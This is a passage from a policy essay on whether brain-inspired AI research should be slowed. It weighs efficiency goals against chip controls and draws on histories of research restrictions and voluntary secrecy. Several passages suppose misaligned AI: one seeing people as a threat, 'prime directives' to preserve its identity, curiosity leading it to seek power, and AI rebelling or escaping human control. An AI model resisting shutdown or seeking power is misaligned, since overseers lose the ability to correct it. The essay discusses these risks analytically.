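Better electrodes would help cortex researchers at least as much as hypothalamus researchers. The roadmap recommends, among other projects, a simulation of the entire mouse cortex, which Byrnes would want to come late. It sympathetically summarizes his case for studying innate drives but omits his case for delaying work on the cortex.

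### Efficiency as the goal

Fellous and colleagues, reporting on an August 2025 workshop, treat AI's heavy use of data and energy as a problem for neuroscience to solve. They want robots that learn from a few examples and AI that keeps learning throughout its lifetime, although Byrnes sees such continued learning as a hazard. They list the potential to "leapfrog current LLMs" among the opportunities, and for the next 20 years or more they hope for an AI supercomputer that uses less than a kilowatt. For comparison, a single H100 chip can draw 0.7 kilowatts.

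Some participants also see cheap AI as good for society. Chiara Bartolozzi, a robotics researcher, hopes that more efficient methods will be "affordable by independent researchers, hence, more democratic and freer". Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist, thinks the main risk from today's language models is that too few people will control them. People with these views would see an algorithm that anyone could run as an achievement, even though it would weaken chip controls.

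The Foresight Institute has invited proposals for using neuroscience to make AI safer, and for helping people keep up with AI. It would fund fine-tuning on brain data, simplified "lo-fi" brain emulations, and neuromorphic systems that perform functions such as empathy. Applicants must show a clear path towards AI that is safer, easier to interpret and more compatible with people. A project could meet that requirement and still show others how to train capable AI cheaply. The institute says it hopes to avoid AI with "alien reasoning", and that hope is a reason to want brain-inspired AI sooner.

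### How often researchers discuss the danger of success

Fellous and colleagues include short personal statements from the workshop's participants. Of the 27 that run alphabetically from Gina Adam's to Blake Richards's, only two discuss the harm a capable, autonomous AI might do by pursuing its own goals. Others mention safety in a narrower sense, such as robots that don't injure anyone. None of the 27 discusses how efficient training would affect chip controls.

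Kanan, who made one of the two statements, expects the first genuinely human-like AI by the mid-2030s and warns that it may not want what people want. He doubts that it would try to wipe out humanity, but thinks it might come to see people as a threat if they forced it to work. He concludes that researchers should study such systems now, so he would probably oppose a slowdown.

The other is by Ali Minai, an electrical engineer, who thinks AI agents need drives and a lasting identity to be generally intelligent. He wants designers to learn from biology how to make agents cooperative, and to build "dogs, not wolves". This is close to Byrnes's interest in social instincts, but Minai doesn't say the instincts should come before the intelligence.

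Another participant, Alexander Ororbia, recommends giving AI "prime directives, such as preserving a system's identity and organization". He doesn't discuss what such a system might do if someone tried to switch it off.

Most of the threats on the workshop's joint list are to the field itself, such as losing students and money to industry. The only harm from AI on the list is misuse, such as spreading false information or invading people's privacy. The students and postdocs' separate list includes weak training in ethics and safety among the field's problems. It also raises the idea of considering people's contributions to safety when awarding grants or hiring.

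These counts are weak evidence of what researchers believe, because the participants were writing briefly about the future of their field, and someone who worries about powerful AI might not have thought to mention it. Mineault and colleagues, who were writing about safety, discuss the possibility of losing control of advanced AI and warn that some ways of copying the brain could increase the risks.

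### When capability work looks like safety work

Researchers can honestly use the safety-sounding words that Byrnes distrusts, such as "controllability" and "robustness", for work that makes AI more capable. Mineault and colleagues use a framework from DeepMind that divides safety into robustness (coping with unexpected situations), specification (doing what people meant) and assurance (checking that a system works as intended). A self-driving car that copes with a snowstorm is safer in the ordinary sense of the word, and it is also a better product.

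Byrnes, however, is worried about a competent system with bad motives. One way to judge a project's contribution is to ask whether it would still help if the AI had motives its designers didn't intend. Assurance would help, because it might reveal those motives. Robustness would probably make things worse, because the system would be harder to stop. Work on specification could prevent the problem if it shaped the AI's motives, but not if it only helped the AI understand instructions.

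Byrnes has also argued directly with Dileep George, who co-founded the brain-inspired AI companies Numenta and Vicarious and joined DeepMind in 2022. George has been open about wanting efficiency. In a 2017 paper in *Science*, he and his colleagues described a brain-inspired vision system that beat deep neural networks at reading text in images while learning from 300 times less data. It could also solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites used for keeping out bots.

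In an interview that Byrnes responded to at length, George compared language models to airships, which were impressive until aeroplanes overtook them. He hopes to keep powerful AI as a tool rather than a successor to humanity. He expects AI to develop gradually enough for people to notice problems and adapt.

Byrnes agrees with much of George's technical picture, including the idea that the cortex runs roughly one learning algorithm. He asks George to work first on how to give such an AI good motives, and says he would then be happy for George to return to studying the cortex. He argues that good motives won't appear by themselves, since a game-playing program that always receives a reward of zero will act at random forever and never try to help anyone. He adds that even a harmless-sounding motive such as curiosity could lead an AI to seek power to prevent anyone from leaving it with nothing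 interesting to do.

Byrnes also doubts that people will fix problems just because they notice them. The Soviet Union ratified a treaty against biological weapons in the 1970s and secretly kept developing them. A company might go on using an AI that cared nothing for people, because the AI would be profitable until it had a chance to rebel.

There is a good case for George's approach, because it is hard to design safety measures for a machine that nobody has built, and aviation became safe largely because investigators learned from crashes. But learning from accidents works only if the early ones are small enough to recover from. George also signed the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, one of which calls for planning and mitigation in proportion to a risk's expected impact. He and Byrnes may therefore disagree more about how large the risk is and how much warning people will get than about whether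 to plan.

### What surveys have asked

The best-known survey of AI researchers, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023, had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading conferences or in leading journals. About 15% of the people invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Roughly 70% of respondents thought AI safety research should have a higher priority. About a third were more optimistic about slower AI progress, and slightly more than a third were more optimistic about faster progress.

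The survey didn't ask about brain research or whether respondents would change their own work. There seems to be no comparable survey of neuroscientists. A useful one would ask whether they would delay publishing a method that cut training computation tenfold, and whether they would assess their projects in advance if their colleagues did too. It would separately report the answers of people who study learning rules. With 300 replies, the margin of error would be about six percentage points if those who replied were similar to those who didn't.

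### What a norm could ask of researchers

A norm against working on efficiency would probably fail, because efficiency is much of what draws people to the field. Asking research groups to write a capability assessment of a page or two before starting a project would be easier. The group would describe what a programmer could do with the result that nobody can do now, and estimate how much data and computation the method might save if it worked as well as the group hoped. It would also explain the safety benefit and consider whether less risky work, such as studying the hypothalamus instead of the cortex, could provide the same benefit.

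The assessment would also specify a result that would make the group pause and ask for advice before telling others. For example, the group could agree to pause if its method matched the skill of the best ordinary method using a tenth of the computation, in both a small model and a larger one. A method that saved only data would not trigger a pause. The group would test two sizes because many tricks help only tiny models, as Magic found.

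A numerical threshold would be little use for a theory of the cortex, because there might not yet be a working program to measure. The group would instead have to rely on its description of what a programmer could do with the theory.

Researchers may also be too optimistic about their own projects, as the Human Brain Project's risk assessments suggest. Someone outside the group could therefore write a second assessment, and the group could later compare both with what happened. Conferences have asked authors to discuss the risks of their papers, but only after the work is finished.

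Grant reviewers and hiring committees could give people credit for careful assessments, much as the students and postdocs at the 2025 workshop suggested. The norm might be easiest to introduce among people already working on safety. Mineault and colleagues say they prefer approaches that don't greatly increase capability, so they would only be applying their own standard if they wrote an estimate for each approach.

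## What happened when governments restricted research funding

A funder that rejects a project stops it only if nobody else pays for it. Past funding restrictions help to estimate r, the replacement rate in the earlier model of delay. Economists have closely studied the limits that President George W. Bush placed on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research in 2001.

### The 2001 limits on stem cell research

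Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human ones in 1998, by a method that destroys an embryo. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund research on existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory). It wouldn't pay anyone to create or study new ones. The policy lasted until March 2009 and didn't restrict private or state funding. Bush said that more than 60 lines would qualify, but five years later the government had approved only 21, according to *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006).

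Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the effect by comparing citations to 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells with citations to 51 on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American laboratories had made the breakthrough in both fields in 1998, but the policy applied only to stem cells. Scientists who build on a key paper nearly always cite it, so citations show roughly how much follow-up work each country did.

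Suppose, with invented numbers, that for every 100 foreign follow-up papers on stem cells, the number of American ones fell from 100 to 45 after 2001, while the equivalent figure for RNA interference fell from 100 to 90. Without the policy, the stem cell figure would also have been expected to fall to 90. Since 45 is half of that, the policy would have cut American output on stem cells by 50%.

The real figures were similar. American follow-up work was 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below it in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below it on average from 2004 to 2007. In 2007 itself, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

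Uncertainty about funding seems to have put many people off even before the rule was announced in August 2001. Scientists had been unsure since the 2000 election whether the money would come, and in April 2001 NIH cancelled its first meeting to review applications a few days before it was due. The drop in 2001 can't be mainly due to the rule itself, because papers take six months to a year to appear.

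Output at the top 25 universities fell by about 33% on average and had nearly recovered by the end of the period, while elsewhere in the United States it fell by 46% and recovered only partly. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 and were unaffected after that. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004, received about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept the restricted work physically separate from anything the government paid for. But Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his work in the field, which now required fundraising and a second laboratory with its own staff and equipment.

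*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted publications instead of citations and found no significant overall effect. From 1999 to 2010, American researchers had a 34% share of papers on human embryonic stem cells and the same share of papers on RNA interference. But only 42 of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published by 2010 appeared in the field's first five years, so a slump in 2002 and 2003 hardly affects the total. Both this study and the citation study are consistent with a restriction that sharply reduced American work for about three years and then gradually lost its effect.

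The policy had its clearest effect on the research it directly restricted. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell*, found that the American share of research on creating new stem cell lines fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005, while the American share of research on how the cells turn into other types rose from 25% to 32%. The percentages for new lines could come from as few as two papers out of eight and five out of 36, so the exact size of the fall means little. But the two changes together suggest that scientists moved to related questions the government would still fund.

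### Who replaced the federal money

Private donors and foreign partners probably accounted for most of the early recovery, which began in 2004. No state awarded grants for this research until New Jersey did in December 2005.

In November 2004 Californians voted to spend $3 billion on stem cell research over ten years, partly in response to the federal limits. *Responsible Oversight of Human Stem Cell Research* (Lomax, Hall and Lo, 2007) describes the legally binding research standards that came with the money. By 2007 the states were providing $250 million a year, whereas the federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2005. Nobody knows what the federal government would have spent without the policy, but in this case the restriction may have attracted more money than it withheld, which would make r greater than 1.

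The restriction also drew attention to the field abroad. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil, where people said that American reluctance gave their countries a real chance to make a difference in regenerative medicine. If a government announced that it would stop funding theories of the cortex because one of them might lead to cheap and powerful AI, it would similarly show its rivals which research to pursue.

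Few scientists seem to have emigrated for good. Capitol Weekly's *study sees stem cell gold rush* reported that stem cell researchers were 5.3 times as likely as other medical researchers to have had a job offer from abroad, but moves abroad rose only briefly. Within the United States, research became concentrated in states that funded it. California accounted for 30% of American publications and Massachusetts for 12%, while output fell in states that offered no funding.

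Replacement money didn't always pay for the research that the restriction had blocked. California set up its programme partly so that scientists could use stem cell lines the federal government wouldn't fund. Yet *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* found that 171 of the 185 studies the programme supported from 2008 to 2011 used lines that had qualified for federal money. Scientists may have preferred cells they already knew well. Whatever the reason, a restriction that lasts several years can influence which tools a field adopts, even after funding resumes.

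Restrictions on the research itself had a larger effect than restrictions on funding. Vakili and colleagues looked at ten countries with strict policies, including Germany, Italy and Japan, and many of the ten had made some of the work illegal. These countries produced only 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% of those on other stem cells and 25% of those on RNA interference. Countries with flexible policies had a larger share of papers on human embryonic stem cells than of papers in the other two fields, so they may have made up for some of the loss.

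### Embryo research and the fertility industry

Bush's policy followed two decades in which the US government had paid for almost no research on human embryos. In the late 1970s, anyone who wanted federal money to study in vitro fertilisation (IVF) needed approval from an ethics board. According to the Guttmacher Institute, the board accepted such research in principle in 1979, but the government disbanded it in 1980 before it had approved any applications. Since 1996 the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which Congress renews every year, has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos. The amendment doesn't ban the experiments themselves, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996*, and Thomson isolated his stem cells in 1998 with private money.

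There is no good comparison group, but the restriction didn't stop IVF. Patients were willing to pay, and more than 2% of American babies are now born after this kind of fertility treatment. The restriction probably did more harm to research that clinics couldn't sell, such as basic work on how embryos develop.

The government also gave up influence over the work by withholding its money. Researchers with federal grants had to submit to ethical review, but private clinics didn't. Stanford law professor Hank Greely told Gitschier in *The Ethics of Our Inquiry* that the American fertility industry is almost entirely unregulated. *THE NEW ABORTION*, a Columbia Law Review article, describes the industry's "Wild West" reputation as exaggerated, because some federal laws and professional guidelines apply to it.

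Direct regulation curbed fertility research that had continued despite the lack of government funding. Some clinics had tried injecting material from young donors' eggs into the eggs of older women. In 2001 the Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over such procedures and required clinics to apply for permission as if they were testing a new drug. *Expected advances in human fertility treatments and their likely translational consequences* argues that this immediately made the research unaffordable for the clinics.

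If brain-inspired AI research similarly moved from universities to companies, funders could no longer ask for capability assessments. The public could be worse off as a result, even if the move slowed the research slightly.

### Experiments on dangerous viruses

In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It asked privately funded scientists to stop as well, but could not require them to. The pause affected 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten. In December 2017 NIH ended the pause and replaced it with a special review, which had allowed two influenza projects to go ahead by early 2019.

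With so few projects, it would be hard to measure the pause's effect on publications the way Furman and colleagues did for stem cells. The pause probably stopped most of the research it covered, because such experiments need expensive high-containment laboratories and attract little private money.

President Donald Trump revived the policy with an executive order in May 2025, and the government suspended 40 projects that year. In July 2026 it ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen hazardous new abilities. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* covered the announcement.

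虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on a Chinese news site, describes the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research. They ban funding for seven kinds of experiment, including those that help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system. They apply to all pathogens, whereas the 2014 pause named three kinds of virus. Researchers and universities must identify risky projects themselves before applying, and an independent board then reviews those projects. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for five years. The government would need a new law to cover privately funded work.

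Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the new rules' vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). One of them, Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. About half of the 40 suspended projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. They remain suspended under the new rules.

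A rule against research that "could reveal an efficient learning algorithm" would have the same weakness as the 2026 policy. Scientists could easily tell whether they were working on a MERS virus, but they would have to guess whether a reviewer might think a theory of the cortex could lead to such an algorithm.

### The long lapse in gun-violence research

Vague wording in a rule can also stop research that the rule allows. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, from using its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". This didn't prohibit research on guns, but Congress also cut $2.6 million from the CDC's budget, exactly what the agency had spent on firearm injuries the year before. The CDC largely avoided the subject for more than two decades. In 2018 Congress clarified that the agency could study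 gun violence, and in the 2020 budget it set aside $25 million for the CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to do that research.

David Stark and Nigam Shah tried to measure the shortfall in 2017 by comparing gun violence with other leading causes of death in the United States. From 2004 to 2015, gun violence received 1.6% of the federal research money that its death toll would predict, and researchers published 4.5% of the predicted number of papers. These figures overstate the effect of the 1996 rule, because governments don't fund research strictly in proportion to deaths. Falls received even less money relative to their death toll, although Congress had not restricted research on them.

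Some researchers continued to study gun violence. Garen Wintemute, an emergency physician at the University of California, Davis, spent more than $1 million of his own money on the research, and in 2017 California opened a research centre there with $5 million. But replacement funding came more slowly than it had for stem cell research, and there was less of it. Gun-violence research offered no cures and had no paying customers, and young scientists had good reason to choose a subject with steadier funding.

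Someone who wants to slow work on the cortex might welcome this sort of caution, since it would affect researchers who never apply for a restricted grant. But it could also discourage people studying dementia or addiction.

### Cuts to the BRAIN Initiative

US neuroscience is already going through an unplanned slowdown, for reasons unrelated to AI. The BRAIN Initiative's budget fell from $680 million in 2023 to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025, a drop of 53% in two years. Temporary funding from a 2016 law fell from a peak of $450 million in 2023 to $91 million in 2025, and Congress didn't make up the difference.

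The cuts could provide a direct estimate of r for neuroscience, but there seems to be no published study of where the affected researchers went. NIH could do one using its records of who applied in 2024 and how reviewers scored them. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off should be similar. NIH could check how many of those who narrowly missed out did their projects anyway, who paid for them, and how many of these applicants now work for AI companies. If 40% had done their projects with other money, r would be at least 0.4 for that group, and higher if someone else had done some of the remaining projects.

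The answer would be imprecise because NIH's other programmes also went through upheaval in 2025, leaving some applicants with fewer alternatives than usual. The cuts also affected every kind of brain research, whereas a restriction on learning research would still let researchers switch topics, as stem cell scientists did.

### When a funding limit works

Four conditions seem to explain most of the difference between these cases. A restriction reduces research more when scientists depend on public money, when they need costly equipment or materials, when its scope is clear, and when no one else wants to pay. The ratings below are rough judgements, and the last three rows apply the same criteria to brain-inspired AI research.

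| Research | Depends on public money? | Needs costly equipment? | Clear boundary? | Would others pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New stem cell lines, 2001 | Mostly | Somewhat | Yes, a date | Yes, after a few years |
| IVF | No | Somewhat | Yes | Yes, patients |
| Virus experiments, 2014 | Mostly | Yes | Fairly | Rarely |
| Gun violence, 1996 | Mostly | No | No | Rarely |
| Recordings and maps of the cortex | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Sometimes |
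| Theories and simulations of the cortex | Partly | No | No | Often |
| Machine learning with ideas from the brain | Rarely | Sometimes | No | Yes, companies |

Within the field, only laboratory work on the cortex resembles the virus experiments. A group that loses its grant can't easily record from thousands of neurons in a mouse, and a funder could define a restriction by brain region and method. But a theorist needs only published data and a laptop to look for the broad outline of cortical learning that Byrnes thinks is missing. Funding limits would therefore affect new measurements more than the theories that worry him most.

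A rule with a clear boundary can be easy to follow but ineffective. In 2001 it was clear which cell lines qualified for funding, and this helped Harvard and others arrange their laboratories so that they could legally continue. The gun-violence rule was unclear, but it discouraged a great deal of research because officials feared another budget cut. A funder who wants to restrain only the cortex theories would still need a clear rule.

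### What the cases imply for the replacement rate

The citation study gives a rough figure for r if one assumes how much of the research would have depended on the restricted money. Call that fraction f. Output then falls by f(1 − r), so

r = 1 − (fall in output) / f.

The table assumes that f was 0.8, meaning that the government would have paid for 80% of American work in the field.

| Period | American output below the expected level | Implied r |
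|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% | 0.36 |
| 2002–2003 | 59% | 0.26 |
| 2004–2007 | 29% | 0.64 |

The average over the seven years is about 0.5, the same as in the middle case of the earlier model. If f was only 0.6, the average would be about 0.3. The true r was probably higher, because these figures leave out work that foreign scientists did by themselves. Foreign replacement counts fully, since an efficient learning algorithm would have much the same effect on chip controls wherever someone found it. Furman and colleagues also measured American output relative to foreign output, so if other countries sped up in response to the policy, the American decline would look larger than it was.

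Donors, states and universities needed about three years to organise alternative funding, so a funding limit slows research most in its early years. A limit could be somewhat useful to a funder who expects strong chip controls to be ready in two or three years. If the controls take eight years, as in the slower estimate for chips that count their own operations, much of the restricted research would have resumed well before they were ready.

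For brain-inspired AI, an r of 0.3 to 0.5 seems plausible for expensive laboratory work during the first few years of a restriction by one large government. For theory and simulation, 0.7 to 0.9 is more likely from the start, because the work is cheap and its boundaries are unclear. An overall r of 0.7 is a reasonable guess, though a widely publicised ban could push it higher, as California's response to Bush suggests. If λ is 0.05 and s is 0.1, as before, an r of 0.7 lowers the yearly chance of discovery from 5% to 4.85% and raises the average wait from 20 years to about 20 years and seven months.

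## Cases in which scientists withheld results or gave up a line of work

Funding limits restrain scientists who want to continue, but a few times scientists have held back by choice. Some did the work and kept the results secret, which gave them a lead and meant that someone could steal the results. Others decided not to do the work, so no one gained a lead.

### Nuclear fission

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. He patented the idea and later gave the patent to the British navy to keep it secret. According to Physics Today (1976), British physicists suspected that he was after money, and secrecy in science was entirely alien to them.

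In New York in January 1939, Szilard heard that scientists in Europe had discovered uranium fission. Whether this could lead to a bomb depended on how many neutrons each split nucleus released, because those neutrons could split other nuclei. If each split causes two more, 80 rounds are enough to split about half a kilogram of uranium.

On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was likely to measure soon how many neutrons each fission released, and raised the idea of keeping such results private. Szilard and a few friends also tried to persuade Niels Bohr, one of the most respected physicists, who doubted that a bomb would follow. The Paris group published its first results in March. When the Americans cabled a formal proposal in early April, Joliot-Curie refused, partly because American newspapers had already reported similar work from a laboratory in Washington.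 On 22 April his group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission (the modern figure is about 2.5). Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about the possibility of a bomb.

One refusal was enough to defeat the plan, and Szilard's own colleagues published too. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (Physics Today, 1976) that self-censorship did not become fairly complete until more than a year later. By then Germany had invaded France, and physicists in Britain and the United States could easily imagine who might use their results against them.

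The best-known result that Leo Szilard and his colleagues withheld concerned graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In 1940, Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University found that graphite absorbed few enough, and Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish. In January 1941, the German physicist Walther Bothe measured German graphite and found that it absorbed too many. The German programme chose heavy water from Norway instead and never built a working reactor. Many accounts partly credit Szilard's secrecy for that failure.

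*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) disputes this. Bothe's graphite contained more boron than any that Fermi considered, and one boron atom absorbs about as many slow neutrons as 200,000 carbon atoms. The Americans succeeded because they found coke in Pennsylvania with exceptionally little boron, according to a summary by the physics publisher EPJ. An older reanalysis concluded that a reactor could have run on Bothe's graphite, so the physics may not be settled. But the Germans seem to have learned the main thing they could have learned from Fermi's figures. In 1941 another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities were the problem, and army officials decided that purer graphite would cost too much, so the secrecy probably delayed the German programme very little.

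Withholding results also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed that well-known American names had disappeared from the journals and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other biologists objected. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique and were giving up work they were best placed to do.

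The letter also asked NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting. The pause was therefore meant to be temporary, and nobody seems to have broken it. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the general pause with precautions that increased with the risk. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and scientists agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, as the feared accidents did not happen.

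Most of the scientists who observed the pause wanted to use the technique and had stopped to find out how to do so safely, so they resumed once there were rules for containment. Commercial interest also grew quickly. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and Berg wrote in 2008 that a similar agreement would be harder to reach now that so many scientists work for companies.

A learning algorithm has no good equivalent of containment. A laboratory can run a risky AI system on a computer with no internet connection, but everyone who worked on it will still know how it learns when they leave.

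### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. Life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium, as might the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria. It could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

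In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror life in *Science*, in an article that came with a technical report of about 300 pages. Several had worked towards making it themselves. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had received government money for early work on a mirror cell but gave up that goal. The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. It asked scientists not to make one without strong evidence that it would be safe, and asked funders to say they wouldn't pay for it. It didn't object to making single mirror molecules, which might be good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

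The response has been favourable so far. Donors have paid for further meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, and in 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. Deciding where research should stop is harder. At a meeting in Manchester in September 2025, scientists disagreed about whether anyone should build a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins. It would make mirror drugs much easier to produce, but it is one of the hardest missing parts of a mirror cell to make.

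Mirror life is the clearest case here of researchers giving up a goal before they reached it. It was also fairly easy to give up, because few laboratories were pursuing it, nobody had a product to sell, most of the benefits were available without making a living cell, and nobody was close to finishing a mirror bacterium.

### Cryptography around 1980

In 1977, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA) warned the IEEE, an engineering society, in a letter that presenting new encryption methods at its symposium might break the law on arms exports. The NSA breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones. Its director later denied that the agency was behind the letter. The symposium went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that the presenters would have their universities' backing in court.

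Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes the compromise that followed this and other disputes. The NSA invited authors to send it their papers when submitting them to a journal. It promised a quick reply and, as far as possible, reasons for any changes it wanted. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or follow the advice.

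By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found problems with only two, which it resolved with the authors. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper, reporting a radical breakthrough, could get past review. George Davida, a computer scientist whose invention the government had temporarily put under a secrecy order, wrote the only dissent from the voluntary review plan. He thought it was too difficult to separate basic research from knowledge people could use directly, and feared that review would become compulsory.

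Wallerstein doubted that other fields could easily copy the system. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of them colleagues, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood their work. A single NIH workshop on brain-inspired AI drew 193 people in person in 2024. Brain-inspired AI also has no equivalent of the NSA, and its most important paper would be the kind of breakthrough the agency feared. Wallerstein's account was an appendix to a National Academy of Sciences review. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), that review concluded that relying on secrecy would discourage research and eventually weaken American security.

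Cryptography also shows how long an idea can stay secret. Public-key encryption lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, worked out the idea in 1970 and a practical version in 1973, and kept both secret. American academics published the idea in 1976 and much the same practical version in 1977. IBM kept a discovery secret for longer. By 1974 it knew about differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking codes by seeing how small changes to a message alter its encrypted form. It kept the method secret after talking to the NSA, and outsiders didn't publish it until 1990.

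### The dispute of December 2026

AI companies have recently faced similar decisions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) openly described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. In November, the company privately shared findings about lattices, the mathematics behind some newer encryption, before publishing them. Knodel argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) that responsible communication sometimes means waiting.

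On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found other weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had promptly told the government. They have restricted access to the findings and aren't publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

Their statement didn't mention a pause, but two days earlier *The New York Times* had reported that both companies had paused this research at the NSA's request. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, said Google had done the same, and one of its sources said that Anthropic had been holding back since October. VandeHei (2026) also reported a request in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, but thought it unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA disputed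 the reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It is therefore fairly clear that the companies are keeping results secret, but less clear which of them have stopped the research, or at whose request.

VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work. That is a reason to stop the research rather than just keep it secret, because spies can't steal results that don't exist. But stopping lets rivals catch up. In *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, Wheatley (2026) cites experts who think the best Chinese models are about 90 days behind. If Chinese companies worked on the same problems at the same pace, a pause that began in October would erase that lead by the end of January.

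According to the Reuters story, the NSA is also considering stricter rules, such as requiring security clearances and a first look at important findings. Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks the government is right to make such decisions about encryption. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on cryptography, accepts that companies should be careful about what they disclose but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that people can trust a code only after others have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without a financial stake hold the same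 view.

The first part of her argument doesn't apply well to learning algorithms. When someone finds that a code is weak, its users can switch to a stronger one, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027. A few months of secrecy are useful because people know how to use that time. If someone found an efficient learning algorithm, nobody could replace chip controls in the same way. But her point about containing discoveries applies fully, especially since two companies had just found weaknesses independently.

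### GPT-2 and the secrets of AI companies

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It published a paper about the method but released only a small version of the model, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

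Two recent graduates of Brown University had already released their own model of the same size in August, after training it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had withheld the trained model but published the learning method, so anyone with enough computing power could repeat the training. The nine-month delay may still have been useful for studying misuse, and it gave other companies an example to follow or reject.

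Companies now withhold much more, and admit that safety isn't the only reason. OpenAI left the model's size, design and training method out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. This kind of secrecy doesn't slow a company's own research.

Withholding a method may not slow rivals for long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining the training in detail. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with comparable results and published its method. OpenAI's release had already shown that the approach worked, which is a large part of what a rival needs to know.

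Companies can also withhold one ability while selling everything else. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. A company gives up far less this way than by forgoing a method that would make every model cheaper to train.

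### Comparing the cases

The ratings below are rough judgements. The last row puts research on brain-inspired learning algorithms on the same scales.

| Case | Groups able to do the work | Ease of rediscovery | Visibility of harm | Commercial reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
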